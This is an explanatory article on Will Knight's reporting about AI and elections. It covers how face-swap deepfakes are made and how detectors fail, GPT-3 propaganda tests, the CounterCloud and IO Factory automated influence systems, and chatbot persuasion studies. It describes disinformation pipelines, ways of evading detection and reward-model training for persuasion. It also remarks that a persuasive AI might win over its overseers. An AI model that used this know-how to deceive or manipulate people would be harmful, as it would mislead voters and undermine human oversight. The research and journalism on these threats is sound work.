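# Will Knight's reporting on AI-generated disinformation and elections

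## Will Knight and his early reporting on deepfakes and machine-written text

Will Knight is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence for the technology magazine WIRED. Since 2018, some of his work has dealt with AI and political deception, including faked video, machine-written propaganda, and chatbots that change their users' views. He was an editor and writer at New Scientist, a British science weekly, until 2008, when he moved to MIT Technology Review and later became its senior editor for AI. The 2008 date comes from his author page, MIT Technology Review's *Will Knight*. A university biography, Stanford HAI's *Will Knight*, says he also wrote about China's AI boom for MIT Technology Review.

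Disinformation is false or misleading material spread with intent to deceive. An influence operation is an organised effort, often by a state, to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The word first appeared in writing in 2017, as the name of a Reddit user who had pasted the face of the actor Gal Gadot onto a pornographic video, according to Prospect's *deepfakes are taking over reality*. The "deep" comes from deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks.

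These categories only partly overlap. A parody face swap is a deepfake but may deceive nobody. A real photograph with a deliberately false caption is disinformation even if no machine learning was used.

### How a face swap works, and why it became cheap

Knight's most substantial early piece on the subject was *Fake America Great Again* (2018), a magazine feature about the race to catch AI fakes. He wrote that until recently, only a film studio with a big budget could swap a face in a video, and the job would probably have cost millions of dollars. Now "anyone with a decent computer and a few hours to spare" could do it. He expected further advances to make fakes more complex and harder to spot. The passage comes second-hand from NextDraft's *Make It Til You Fake It*, a newsletter item that recommended the feature.

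*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail the method behind most face swaps of that period. The method uses an autoencoder, a neural network made up of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short numerical code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. To swap the faces of two people, A and B, a programmer trains one encoder on pictures of both and a separate decoder for each person. Because both faces pass through the same encoder, it captures what they share, such as the angle of the head and the lighting, while each decoder captures what is distinctive about one person's face.

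The programmer then feeds in a frame of A and runs the resulting code through B's decoder, which produces B's face at A's angle and in A's light. The software aligns the faces from frame to frame, because jitter reveals the fake. It then pastes the new face into the original footage and blends the seam. Dolhansky and colleagues blended only a thin strip along the edge, because blending the whole face tended to produce an average of the two people.

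Swapping faces this way did not require a visual-effects artist. Anyone could download the software, and training it on one pair of faces took about a day on a single consumer graphics card. That is longer than Knight's figure of a few hours, but the difference hardly matters when compared with a film studio's budget. Producing many different swaps was still slow, because each new pair of faces needed another day of training.

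### Presidential deepfakes and "don't panic"

In the summer of 2019 Knight published three stories about deepfakes within a month. The first, "Facebook, Google, Twitter aren't prepared for presidential deepfakes", appeared in MIT Technology Review on August 6. Knight reported a warning from Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who then chaired the House Intelligence Committee, that none of the three companies seemed to have a clear plan for fake video ahead of the 2020 presidential election. Schiff said they had started to think seriously about the problem but had much more work to do.

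Knight himself worried that a deepfake might sway voters at the last moment. As an example of a damaging video, he cited a clip of Nancy Pelosi, the House Speaker, that someone had doctored to make her seem to slur her words and that had spread rapidly that May. The clip is weak evidence about AI, since ordinary editing software is enough to make one like it. Researchers call such clips "cheapfakes".

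Then he told readers not to panic, because ways to catch deepfakes were emerging. One was to look for irregular blinking. But Knight called detection "something of an arms race", since a faker can usually train an algorithm to fix a known flaw. This had already happened with blinking. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) explain in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* that early face swaps blinked too little because the training pictures rarely showed people with their eyes closed. Soon after researchers published the blinking test, the next generation of tools added blinking.

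Knight put more faith in the method that Agarwal and colleagues proposed, which he described as "more foolproof". It relies on people's characteristic ways of moving their heads and faces as they talk. Software tracks 20 such movements in a video, including the raising of the inner brow, the tightening of the lips and the tilt of the head. For each ten-second clip, it calculates how strongly each of the 190 pairs of movements is correlated, so every clip becomes a list of 190 numbers. A classifier learns the region where one politician's genuine clips fall and treats anything outside it as suspect. It needs no fakes for training, which is useful when fakes change every few months.

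A deepfake doesn't match the signature because someone else supplies the movement. In a face swap or a "puppet-master" fake, where a performer controls the target's whole head, the expressions are the impersonator's. In a lip-sync fake, the mouth moves to match a new soundtrack while the rest of the face moves as it did in the original video.

The usual score for a detector is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the review draft of *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), the model of Barack Obama averaged 0.93 on ten-second clips and 0.98 on longer segments, and heavy recompression of the video barely lowered its scores. But the researchers had trained it on Obama's weekly addresses. On interviews in which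 he looked at the interviewer or paused and looked down, the score fell to 0.61. Retraining with such interviews raised it only to 0.82.

Knight wrote that the approach works only for people the system has been trained on, but that it "could at least keep presidential candidates safe from attack". That was too hopeful, because candidates spend a good part of a campaign in interviews, where the method was weakest. When researchers adapted it to Ukraine's president in *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022), they conceded that mannerisms vary with the setting and that the approach is impractical beyond a few world leaders because it needs hours of footage. It therefore doesn't protect people such as school principals or local candidates.

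### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

A deepfake detector that works on anyone must be trained on many examples, and few existed in 2019. On September 5, Facebook, Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and a group of universities announced a public contest to address the shortage. Knight covered it the same day under the headline "Facebook is making its own AI deepfakes to head off a disinformation disaster".

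The headline was literally true. Facebook's researchers filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to let software manipulate their faces, and Dolhansky and colleagues used footage of 960 of them to build the dataset. The training set held about 119,000 ten-second clips, including some 100,000 fakes that the team had made using several methods. Entrants could check their progress on a public test set of 4,000 clips, but the ranking depended on 10,000 clips that no entrant saw. Half of these came from the internet, and half showed actors who appeared nowhere else in the data. The organisers also altered most of their own test clips with blurring, frame-rate changes, overlaid text and, in the hidden set, the dog-face filter familiar from social media.

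The results of the Deepfake Detection Challenge came out in June 2020, and WIRED was among the outlets that covered them. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted more than 35,000 models for a share of $1 million. The best model on the public test set classified 82.56% of clips correctly. On the hidden set, Selim Seferbekov's winning model scored 65.18%, where guessing would have scored 50%. The runner-up had ranked 37th on the public leaderboard. Meta's researchers called detection "still very much an unsolved problem".

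Even the 65% figure slightly overstates how well the winner did. The contest ranked models by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and a program that gives every clip a 50% chance of being fake scores about 0.69. Seferbekov's model scored 0.20 on the hidden clips that Facebook had made and 0.66 on those from the internet. It had learned to recognise Facebook's deepfakes, but on other people's its probabilities were barely more useful than guessing 50% every time. It could still rank videos by suspicion to some extent, as the best AUC on the internet clips was 0.734.

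A contest with a half-fake test set also can't show how well a detector would work where fakes are rare. Dolhansky and colleagues point out that deepfakes may make up less than one in a million of the videos on a real platform. A detector that wrongly flags just 1% of genuine videos would raise 10,000 false alarms for every million of them, while finding perhaps one fake.

Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told reporters at the time that deepfakes were "currently not a big issue" for the company, but that he wanted to have the tools ready in advance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*.

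### How detectors do on later fakes

The contest's main finding still holds. Detectors do well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on but badly on new kinds.

The clearest evidence comes from fakes that people encountered online. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected video, audio and images that users of social media and of a checking service had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Three openly available video detectors scored AUCs between 0.50 and 0.63 on this material, down from between 0.87 and 0.96 on the test sets in their original papers. Commercial tools did better, with the best correctly classifying 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio. The audio figure is on the high side because the team sometimes consulted commercial detectors when deciding which clips were fake. The researchers estimate that trained human analysts would reach at least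 90%.

Part of the commercial advantage may come simply from upkeep. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) took a simple open method that had failed on this benchmark, tuned its settings more carefully and scored 81%, almost matching the best paid image tool.

Political deepfakes are no easier to detect. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfake incidents on social media. The best academic or government detector reached an AUC of about 0.74 on video, almost the same as the best contest entries had scored on internet videos five years earlier. The fakes differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they give little reason to think free detectors have improved. Paid tools generally did better on this test too.

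In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a product of their company, BitMind, that draws on a running competition between people who make fakes and people who detect them. On the 2024 videos, it scored an AUC of 0.82, ahead of the best earlier commercial result of 0.79. But the one-in-a-million problem requires false alarms to be rare, and with false alarms held to 1%, the product caught only 24% of the fakes. A company testing its own product has every reason to look for a more favorable result, so this one deserves to be taken seriously.

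Fakes from the newest generators are harder to detect because the generators produce an entire scene from a written description or a single picture, so there is no pasted face to find and no pair of faces to train on. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 18 detectors on 10,000 videos after simulating the compression that clips undergo as people repost them across platforms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. One of the strongest fell from an AUC of 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five rounds of re-encoding, because compression wipes out the faint pixel traces it depends on. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 26 of 63 pairings of a detector with a source of fakes had an AUC below 0.5, which means the detector tended to score real footage as more likely to be fake than the generated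 footage.

People often fail to recognise deepfake videos. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people silent five-second clips of a single person speaking, as in an official statement or a studio interview. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fully generated clips as fake, compared with roughly 70 to 75% for two collections built largely around older kinds of face manipulation. They also mistook about a quarter of the real clips for fakes.

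Researchers made the fakes in these 2026 tests themselves, and mostly ran published detectors without retraining them on the new generators. A well-maintained commercial service would probably do better. Still, newsrooms are in a poor position to identify fakes in practice. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) describes a fake recording from January 2024 in which a Maryland school principal seemed to make racist remarks. The principal received death threats, and the police needed two forensic experts and FBI consultants to establish where the clip came from. The same guide cites a University of Mississippi experiment in which journalists sometimes relied too much on a detector, especially when it agreed with their first instinct.

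### GPT-3 as a propaganda writer

In 2019 Knight covered machine-written text as well as video. On August 13 he wrote a story headed "Nvidia just made it easier to build smarter chatbots and slicker fake news". It concerned large language models, the AI systems that chatbots run on, which train on text and write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In 2020 OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, a much-discussed model of this type, and researchers could then test whether it could write propaganda.

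*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested GPT-3 on six jobs that are common in disinformation campaigns. OpenAI had restricted access to the model but gave the researchers free use of it. WIRED covered the paper in May 2021.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
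| Elaboration | Turn a headline into a medium-length story that fits a given worldview | Good, and consistent after extra training |
| Manipulation | Rewrite a news article with a new slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | Invent new narratives for a conspiracy theory like QAnon | Easily matched the style; effect on followers unknown |
| Wedging | Aim divisive messages at groups, for instance by race or religion | Credible within minutes, with a human partner; used stereotypes and racist language |
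| Persuasion | Change people's views on a political issue | Some survey respondents changed position |

Most of the table describes the quality of the writing, which is weak evidence of whether anyone would believe it. The last row covers persuasion, which the researchers tested on an audience, as Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* reported. They picked two international issues, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. The share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and humans selected.

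This result is striking but easy to misread. The useful measure is the persuasion effect, which is the average change in a stated opinion or voting intention that a message or conversation causes, measured against a comparison group or an earlier answer. "Doubled" does not show how large that effect is, because a rise from 5% to 10% is a shift of 5 percentage points, while a rise from 30% to 60% is a shift of 30. Humans also discarded the weaker messages, so the survey measured the combined work of a model and an editor. Survey answers also do not necessarily translate into votes.

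CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the humans in a disinformation campaign, because its prose tended to lose focus and it drifted towards extreme views. The researchers wrote of the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of a future full of automated deception. But they regarded their results as a low-end estimate, because a government with more money and fewer scruples could get more out of such a system.

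The study's point of comparison was the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that used hundreds of people to interfere in the 2016 US election. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*, no autonomous system at the time could replace the entire agency. Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote the study, told Axios that the advantage was scale, because operators could try many variants of a message and "see what sticks". He also thought that open-source versions of GPT-3 would probably appear, and that OpenAI's control over access would then no longer be much of a safeguard.

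CSET recommended that platforms go after the fake accounts spreading machine-written text rather than try to detect the text itself, which blended in too well with human writing. That advice assumed that people ran the campaign, choosing the prompts and discarding the bad drafts. Two years later, in an experiment called CounterCloud, language models wrote political rebuttals and published them on a closed site without human help.

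## CounterCloud, the $400 propaganda system

At the end of August 2023, WIRED published Knight's story "It Costs Just $400 to Build an AI Disinformation Machine". An anonymous developer had built the machine, called CounterCloud, with ChatGPT and other AI tools.

WIRED was not the first to report on CounterCloud. In *Hacking Reality*, a talk at a security conference, Banias (2023) credited the news site The Debrief for its article *Inside CounterCloud*. But other outlets repeated Knight's version. Within a week, SOFX's *The Rise of AI-Driven Disinformation Highlighted by CounterCloud* (2023) and Business Insider's *A developer built a 'propaganda machine' using OpenAI tech* (2023) had both retold it and credited WIRED. According to SOFX, Knight also pointed out that ordinary politicians had begun to use the same technology. For instance, the Republican National Committee had made an AI-generated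 video attacking Joe Biden.

The developer used the name Nea Paw and claimed to be a cybersecurity professional. Most public information about CounterCloud comes from a video Paw narrated, so it is largely the developer's own account.

### How the system worked

To give CounterCloud material to argue with, Paw supplied hand-picked RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of a site's newest articles) and a list of Twitter accounts. The feeds included the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik and the American site The Daily Beast, according to Protection Group International (PGI), a company that investigates online influence operations.

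The first version of CounterCloud only contradicted whatever article Paw fed it. Paw soon decided that this was not enough and gave the system two lists of political views, one to promote and one to oppose, along with sources likely to match each. Changing the lists would change the propaganda it produced. For the test, Paw had it favour the United States over Russia and Biden over Trump, partly for practical reasons. Russian state media publish so much that a new article to rebut appeared every few minutes, and adding the American candidates brought in articles by Western journalists as well.

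A module Paw called the gatekeeper then checked whether each article was worth answering. A report of a football score, for example, is not.

If an article passed, the system sent its text to the language model with instructions to write a reply. Some replies cast doubt on the accuracy of the original, while others used invented stories or made-up historical events. The software varied the tone, style and structure at random to make the articles harder to recognise as the work of one author. Paw thought that rebuttal suited the machine because "disagreeing with someone is much easier than creating a fresh argument yourself". The original article supplies the topic, the names and the order of events, so the model has less to make up and is less likely to drift off topic, a weakness that the Georgetown researchers had noticed in GPT-3.

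The system then added the features of a news site. It created a fake journalist, with a name, biography and photograph, to suit the article's language and likely place of origin. It reused the original article's pictures where it could and otherwise generated new ones. Some articles also had an audio clip of a newsreader reading a summary, and some had fake reader comments. Paw used these extras in moderation.

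The system handled Twitter in much the same way. It read tweets from the chosen accounts, and the gatekeeper picked out those worth a reply. The system then drafted counter-tweets to opponents and marked friendly tweets for a like or a retweet.

Paw began in the first week of April 2023 and had all of this running by the start of May. The system then ran for three days without any human input. Paw mentioned a few missteps and some adjustments to the instructions, but was very pleased with the result.

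Paw then replaced OpenAI's model with an open one, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without a company seeing the instructions or cutting off the service. The switch was harder than expected. It took two weeks, and Paw had to rewrite every instruction. The open model also produced hate speech so readily that Paw found it upsetting, and the project limited such material to one of its seven types of fake comment. In a two-day run with the same feeds and views, the open model did almost as well as the commercial one. Paw predicted that the remaining gap would stop mattering within a year.

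### What the $400 paid for

WIRED's headline put the cost of building CounterCloud at $400, but Paw said the system cost less than $400 a month to operate, after two people had worked on the project for two months. Another account gives a total of $800, which is probably the monthly figure counted twice.

At the reported output of 20 articles a day, or about 600 a month, CounterCloud's $400 monthly running cost comes to about 67 cents per article. The project also projected that $4,000 a month would pay for 200 articles a day, which multiplies both figures by ten and leaves the cost per article unchanged. Nobody ran the system at that size. The 67-cent figure slightly overstates the cost per article, because the same budget also covered some 50 tweets a day.

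The $400 price leaves out labour. If the two people worked full time and would otherwise have earned $5,000 a month each, their four months of combined work would be worth $20,000, or fifty months of running costs. Spread over a year's output of 7,200 articles, that adds about $2.80 to each, for a total of about $3.50. The headline therefore badly understates what the system cost to build. It is less wrong about the cost of propaganda, since $3.50 is still very little for an article, and whoever has built such a system can run a second copy without paying for the work again.

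Within a year, labour had become cheap too. The Star's *The quick, cheap, easy process of building an AI-generated disinformation website* (2024) reported that Jack Brewster, a journalist at NewsGuard, which tracks online misinformation, set up an automated political site in two days. Brewster's own account is The Wall Street Journal's *How I Built an AI-Powered, Self-Running Propaganda Machine for $105* (2024). This time the price included the developer, a freelancer in Pakistan who charged $80. The other $25 went on the web address and hosting. Brewster estimated the running costs at about $8 a month for 50 to 100 articles a day, or roughly half a cent per article. A reporter at 404 Media paid a freelancer in Turkey $365.63 to build a similar site and published 53 articles in one day.

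These sites did less than CounterCloud. Brewster's site rewrote stories from real news outlets to favour one candidate for the US Senate in Ohio, first the Republican Bernie Moreno and then, after a small change to the instructions, the Democrat Sherrod Brown. Some of the stories were ridiculous: one turned a local woman's obituary into an advertisement for Moreno, claiming he shared many of her values, and another invented a surprise visit by Brown to a fig festival.

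The freelancer told Brewster that he had built more than 500 AI news sites, and his listing offered them as a source of passive income. This fits the view of the writer Tim Boucher, whom The Debrief asked for comment. In *In The Debrief on AI-Powered Disinformation & CounterCloud*, he argued that advertising money is the clearer motive for such tools, and that someone who only wanted income would test different political views and keep whichever drew the most traffic. PGI likewise thought a few adverts would easily cover CounterCloud's $400 a month.

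### "Convincing" 90% of the time

Paw claimed that the system produced convincing content 90% of the time. PGI objected that Paw never explained what "convincing" meant or how anyone had measured it. The objection is correct and serious, because a reader might call an article convincing if it is fluent, if it looks like a journalist's work, or if it changed the reader's mind. Only the last is a persuasion effect, and the CounterCloud project included no measurement of it.

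For the economics, though, it matters surprisingly little whether 90% is right. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) includes a cost model that depends on the share of machine output that a propagandist can actually use. In simplified form, call that share p. Let c be the cost of generating a draft, r the cost of having a person check it, and h the cost of an article by a human writer. Each usable machine-written article then costs (c + r) / p, and the machine is cheaper as long as

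p > (c + r) / h

If a CounterCloud draft costs 67 cents, a quick check costs $2, and a human writer costs $30, the system is cheaper than the writer when more than about 9% of its drafts are usable. Even if Paw had overstated the share of usable drafts by a factor of ten, the system would still have been roughly competitive.

But CounterCloud's selling point was that nobody read the articles first, so the failures would have been published with the rest. At 20 articles a day and a 90% success rate, a supposed news organisation would have published two bad ones every day. Brewster's obituary gives some idea of what a bad one can look like. A private experiment can't show whether such mistakes would expose a site or whether readers would just scroll past them.

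There is better evidence that machine-written propaganda can persuade. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* cites an experiment in which articles by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. CounterCloud used newer models, so it is reasonable to think that some of its articles would have persuaded some readers. However, this is an inference from a study that used other articles, which researchers gave participants to read.

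PGI had two other complaints. The first was that the system could not fit conspiracy theories smoothly into news articles. Paw says that the model wrote them well enough but that they looked out of place in a newspaper, so the project moved them to the comments. The second was that AI fails to produce anything new, and that novelty is the real danger online. This complaint is weaker than the first, because much propaganda repeats a few themes, and GPT-3 had done best at repetition in the Georgetown tests.

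The larger gap in the evidence is that CounterCloud never had an audience. Paw kept the site behind a password, and the system displayed mock-ups of its tweets there but never sent them. SOFX wrote that Sputnik's tweets "received rebuttals" from a CounterCloud account, which is misleading because no rebuttals were sent. Paw had been tempted to go live and see how people responded, but decided that this would mean "actively pushing out disinformation and propaganda", as quoted in Business Insider.

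That was the responsible choice, but it left the hardest parts of an influence operation untested. New sites have no readers, new accounts have no followers, and platforms remove accounts that behave like bots. Paw showed that a very small team could automate the writing, but not that anyone would have seen the result. Someone has since run an automated newsroom in public. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a site that published 94 articles with the help of bots that sought interviews under fake bylines. Three years after CounterCloud, DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepted that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns but regarded their influence on public opinion as an open question.

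### Paw's doubts about the remedies

Paw did not think anyone had a good way to stop systems like CounterCloud. Paw argued that blaming OpenAI would be like blaming Google for phishing because it made Gmail. Software that detects AI writing would start an arms race with people trying to disguise it, and create something like a second antivirus industry. Regulation reminded Paw of the 1990s export controls on encryption, because models without safeguards would always be available somewhere. Paw still expected that society would have to try some combination of these measures.

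The argument about open models is the strongest, and CounterCloud itself is some evidence for it. Losing access to ChatGPT would have delayed the project by two weeks, which matters but would not stop a government.

Later work has mostly borne out Paw's forecast about open models. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, tested four small models that run on ordinary consumer hardware. He gave each model eight political characters to play, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right commenter, and had it reply to 180 Reddit discussions. The models produced 11,520 replies in total and generally stayed in character. The choice of character affected the replies more than the choice of model did. When a character had to answer a counter-argument, its replies became more ideological and more often extreme.

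Another copy of one of the four models did all the scoring, with no human raters, so it also scored that model's own output. Olejnik did not measure whether the output persuaded anyone. The study supports the modest claim that small open models can steadily produce political arguments in a consistent voice. It doesn't show that they had caught up with the best commercial models, but a propagandist may not need models that good.

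Olejnik concluded that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into finding and disrupting campaigns. This is similar to the Georgetown advice to go after fake accounts. He also noticed that these characters were more consistent than real people, so an account that never drifts from its persona may be identifiable as fake.

Paw's preferred answer was to show the public how CounterCloud works. The system would go online, clearly marked as disinformation, and visitors could look behind the scenes and enter their own feeds and political views. Boucher agreed, and also wanted such tools to be open source so that many groups with different opinions could use them and no single one would dominate. PGI also put public education first, though it wanted detection tools and regulation as well.

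Education is a sensible aim, but a public CounterCloud would have been a risky way to pursue it. Visitors who could enter their own views would have had a free propaganda service, and the articles would have circulated without the website's warning label. Paw's video had already explained the system at much less risk. Neither Paw nor Boucher offered evidence that seeing such a system makes people harder to fool, though Paw expected the public to adapt in time, much as people have learned to ignore advertisements.

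### An operation that measures its results

CounterCloud had no readers, so it published each article and moved on to the next without data on which ones worked. Paw expected later systems to use audience figures to adjust their own output, and in 2026 a team that included Olejnik built one that ran on a simulated social network. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, and Olejnik's *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* explains it more plainly.

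The main experiments put 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 AI "operators" on the same network. An AI manager gave the operators private guidance. The researchers set the goals and limits in advance, and the AI agents then chose every action. The campaign had ten phases. The operators first studied the population and devised messages, then set up accounts and began to post. Later they relayed one another's material so that it seemed to come from several sources, joined other users' conversations and tried to reach more users. Throughout, the software recorded which users saw which posts and how their opinions changed. The manager could use those measurements to revise its guidance or return the campaign to an earlier phase.

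Every simulated user had a score from 0 to 10 on each topic. To measure each campaign's effect, the researchers ran the same network again without the manager and the operators and compared the changes in the average scores. They did this 13 times for each campaign. One campaign raised support for eating insects and trust in Russia by 0.13 points each, relative to the runs without operators. The other lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

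It is tempting to read these as persuasion effects, but a formula produced them. Whenever a simulated user came across a relevant post, a language model judged the post, and the user's score moved by an amount that the software calculated as follows:

change = persuasiveness of the post × trust in its source × the user's responsiveness × a discount for repetition × a fixed rate for the topic × direction × the judge's confidence

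The researchers set several of these numbers themselves. If they had doubled the fixed rate, the shifts would have been roughly twice as large, at least until scores reached the ends of the scale. The formula also makes little allowance for people who see through a post and move the other way. Under these rules, a campaign that gets relevant posts in front of enough users will almost certainly succeed in the simulation. About half of the users had some interaction with an operator, but there was one operator for every ten users, a far higher ratio than a campaign could hope for on a large platform.

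Olejnik and colleagues write in the paper that the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness". Olejnik's own account goes further, presenting the work as a demonstration that AI can now operate a whole information campaign. That is fair as a claim about engineering, because an open model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, kept a thousand accounts working towards a goal through all ten phases, which is much more than CounterCloud did. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) also conclude that commercially available technology is now enough to build largely autonomous disinformation systems. Their report, *Beyond Spam Bots*, comes from a NATO-affiliated research centre that does not speak for NATO.

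Even inside the simulation, the benefit of measuring and adjusting is unclear. The researchers mainly compared a network with the campaign to one without it. To isolate the value of the feedback, they would have had to compare the campaign with an otherwise identical one whose manager never saw the results.

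## Chatbots that change people's views

Two months after his story about CounterCloud, which generated articles, Knight described a different worry, that chatbots could change people's views just by talking with them. He was speaking to Arthur Holland Michel of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit, which released the interview on October 26, 2023. The transcript is Carnegie Council's *Tales from the Hype Beat* (2023).

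Knight reasoned that because a conversation with another person can slightly shift your views, a very similar conversation with a machine can probably do the same. A company could use this to promote a position or a product, and a government could run a misinformation campaign too subtle to feel like one. His example was Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, recommending a product very convincingly because someone had programmed it to do so.

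Knight also thought the method for building a persuasive chatbot already existed. ChatGPT had become popular partly because OpenAI trained it on people's ratings of its answers, and he thought the same process could make a model convincing on behalf of a cause or an advertiser.

### Training on human ratings

The technical name is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a language model that can continue a text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers usually show it some example answers first, and then do the following:

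1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Many people do this for many thousands of questions.
2. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts these choices. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
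3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model, since it might otherwise learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

None of these steps checks whether an answer is true. Raters may catch some errors, but they can also prefer a false answer that sounds right to a true one that sounds awkward. The same steps work for other goals. If developers ask raters "Which answer changed your mind?" instead of "Which answer is better?", they get a reward model for persuasion. Knight was therefore right about the mechanics, but it is still unclear how much more persuasive the method would make a chatbot.

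### Long-term danger, regulation and secrecy

Knight thought this risk was getting little attention, partly because people were busy talking about superintelligence. He believed that people worried about long-term existential danger were pushing aside researchers who worked on bias and influence campaigns. The British government was about to hold an international summit focused largely on existential danger. Knight feared that governments would neglect the problems for which they could hold companies to account.

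This complaint looks weaker in hindsight. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which was launched at the same summit and has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, helped run the largest experiments on chatbot persuasion. The two worries also overlap, because an AI system that is good at changing minds might win over the people who oversee it.

Knight doubted meaningful regulation was coming, and said much of what he saw felt like "theater". The US government hoped AI would bring economic and military advantages, so he expected it to prefer voluntary rules to anything that would slow the industry. Rich companies were also lobbying to prevent stricter laws.

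The companies' secrecy annoyed him more. They said they might have the most powerful technology in history, but they would not let outsiders examine it. Some wanted a permit system that, as Knight saw it, would include only themselves. "That does not feel like science," he said.

### Three elections

In December 2025, two large studies tested whether chatbots can change political views. In the one published in Nature, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters chat with a bot that supported one of two candidates.

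Participants first rated their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 and chose the policy that mattered most to them, though some of the Americans chose a personal quality instead, such as trustworthiness. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one candidate's bot for three rounds of messages, then asked for the rating again. They had instructed the bot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and had given it the person's starting preference. Because the assignment was random, a gap between the two groups afterwards is good evidence that the bots caused it.

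| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups, in points | Gap when the bots could not use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 (Harris or Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 | No such version |
| Canada, 2025 (Carney or Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 (Trzaskowski or Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

These gaps are between people who talked to opposing bots, so if both bots were equally persuasive, each moved its average listener by half the gap, or about 1.5 points in the US and about 5 in the other countries. The effect was larger among people who started out opposed to the bot's side. When the talk was about policy, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump, according to Cornell University's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026).

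Waldron called the larger of these shifts roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements. The researchers were more cautious in the journal's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), writing that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of advertisements, particularly in the US. Their cautious description is better because 3.9 points is the best result from the more successful bot.

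A reviewer also pointed out that a move from 100 to 98 on a preference scale is unlikely to change a vote. But the researchers had asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris bot raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump bot raised Trump's share by 1.4. The bots would not reach everyone, but if they did, such shifts could matter in a close race.

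The US result was probably so small because Americans already knew a lot about Trump. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the gap was 22.7 points among the 193 voters who had no extreme view beforehand. If this pattern holds generally, chatbots threaten obscure ballot measures and local races much more than presidential elections.

The last column of the table suggests that much of the chatbots' persuasive effect comes from facts. But the instructions for the fact-free bots also banned rationality and critical thinking, which one reviewer called "extremely lobotomizing", so some of the drop may come from a worse chatbot. In Poland, telling the bot not to tailor its arguments to the individual made no significant difference.

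Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but it's less clear whether they knew its purpose. A press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), says they knew it would try to persuade them. But according to the peer review file, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and that the experiment was meant to see how humans and AI interact. That makes the US experiment a weaker guide to an openly partisan campaign bot, but a better guide to Knight's scenario, in which people trust an assistant that somebody has secretly given an agenda.

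The researchers contacted the Americans again more than a month later. On average, people had kept about a third of their initial change in candidate preference. But when they directly compared the two randomly assigned groups, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The initial effect was small and some people did not return, so the test could easily have missed a real lasting effect.

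### Size, training and facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) examines what makes chatbots persuasive. The study covered 19 models and 707 political issues, using nearly 77,000 responses from adults in the UK. The researchers measured persuasion against a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation.

Knight's starting point is well supported. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with the larger GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. This is a reason to worry more about chatbots than about machine-written articles like CounterCloud's, at least when people are paying attention.

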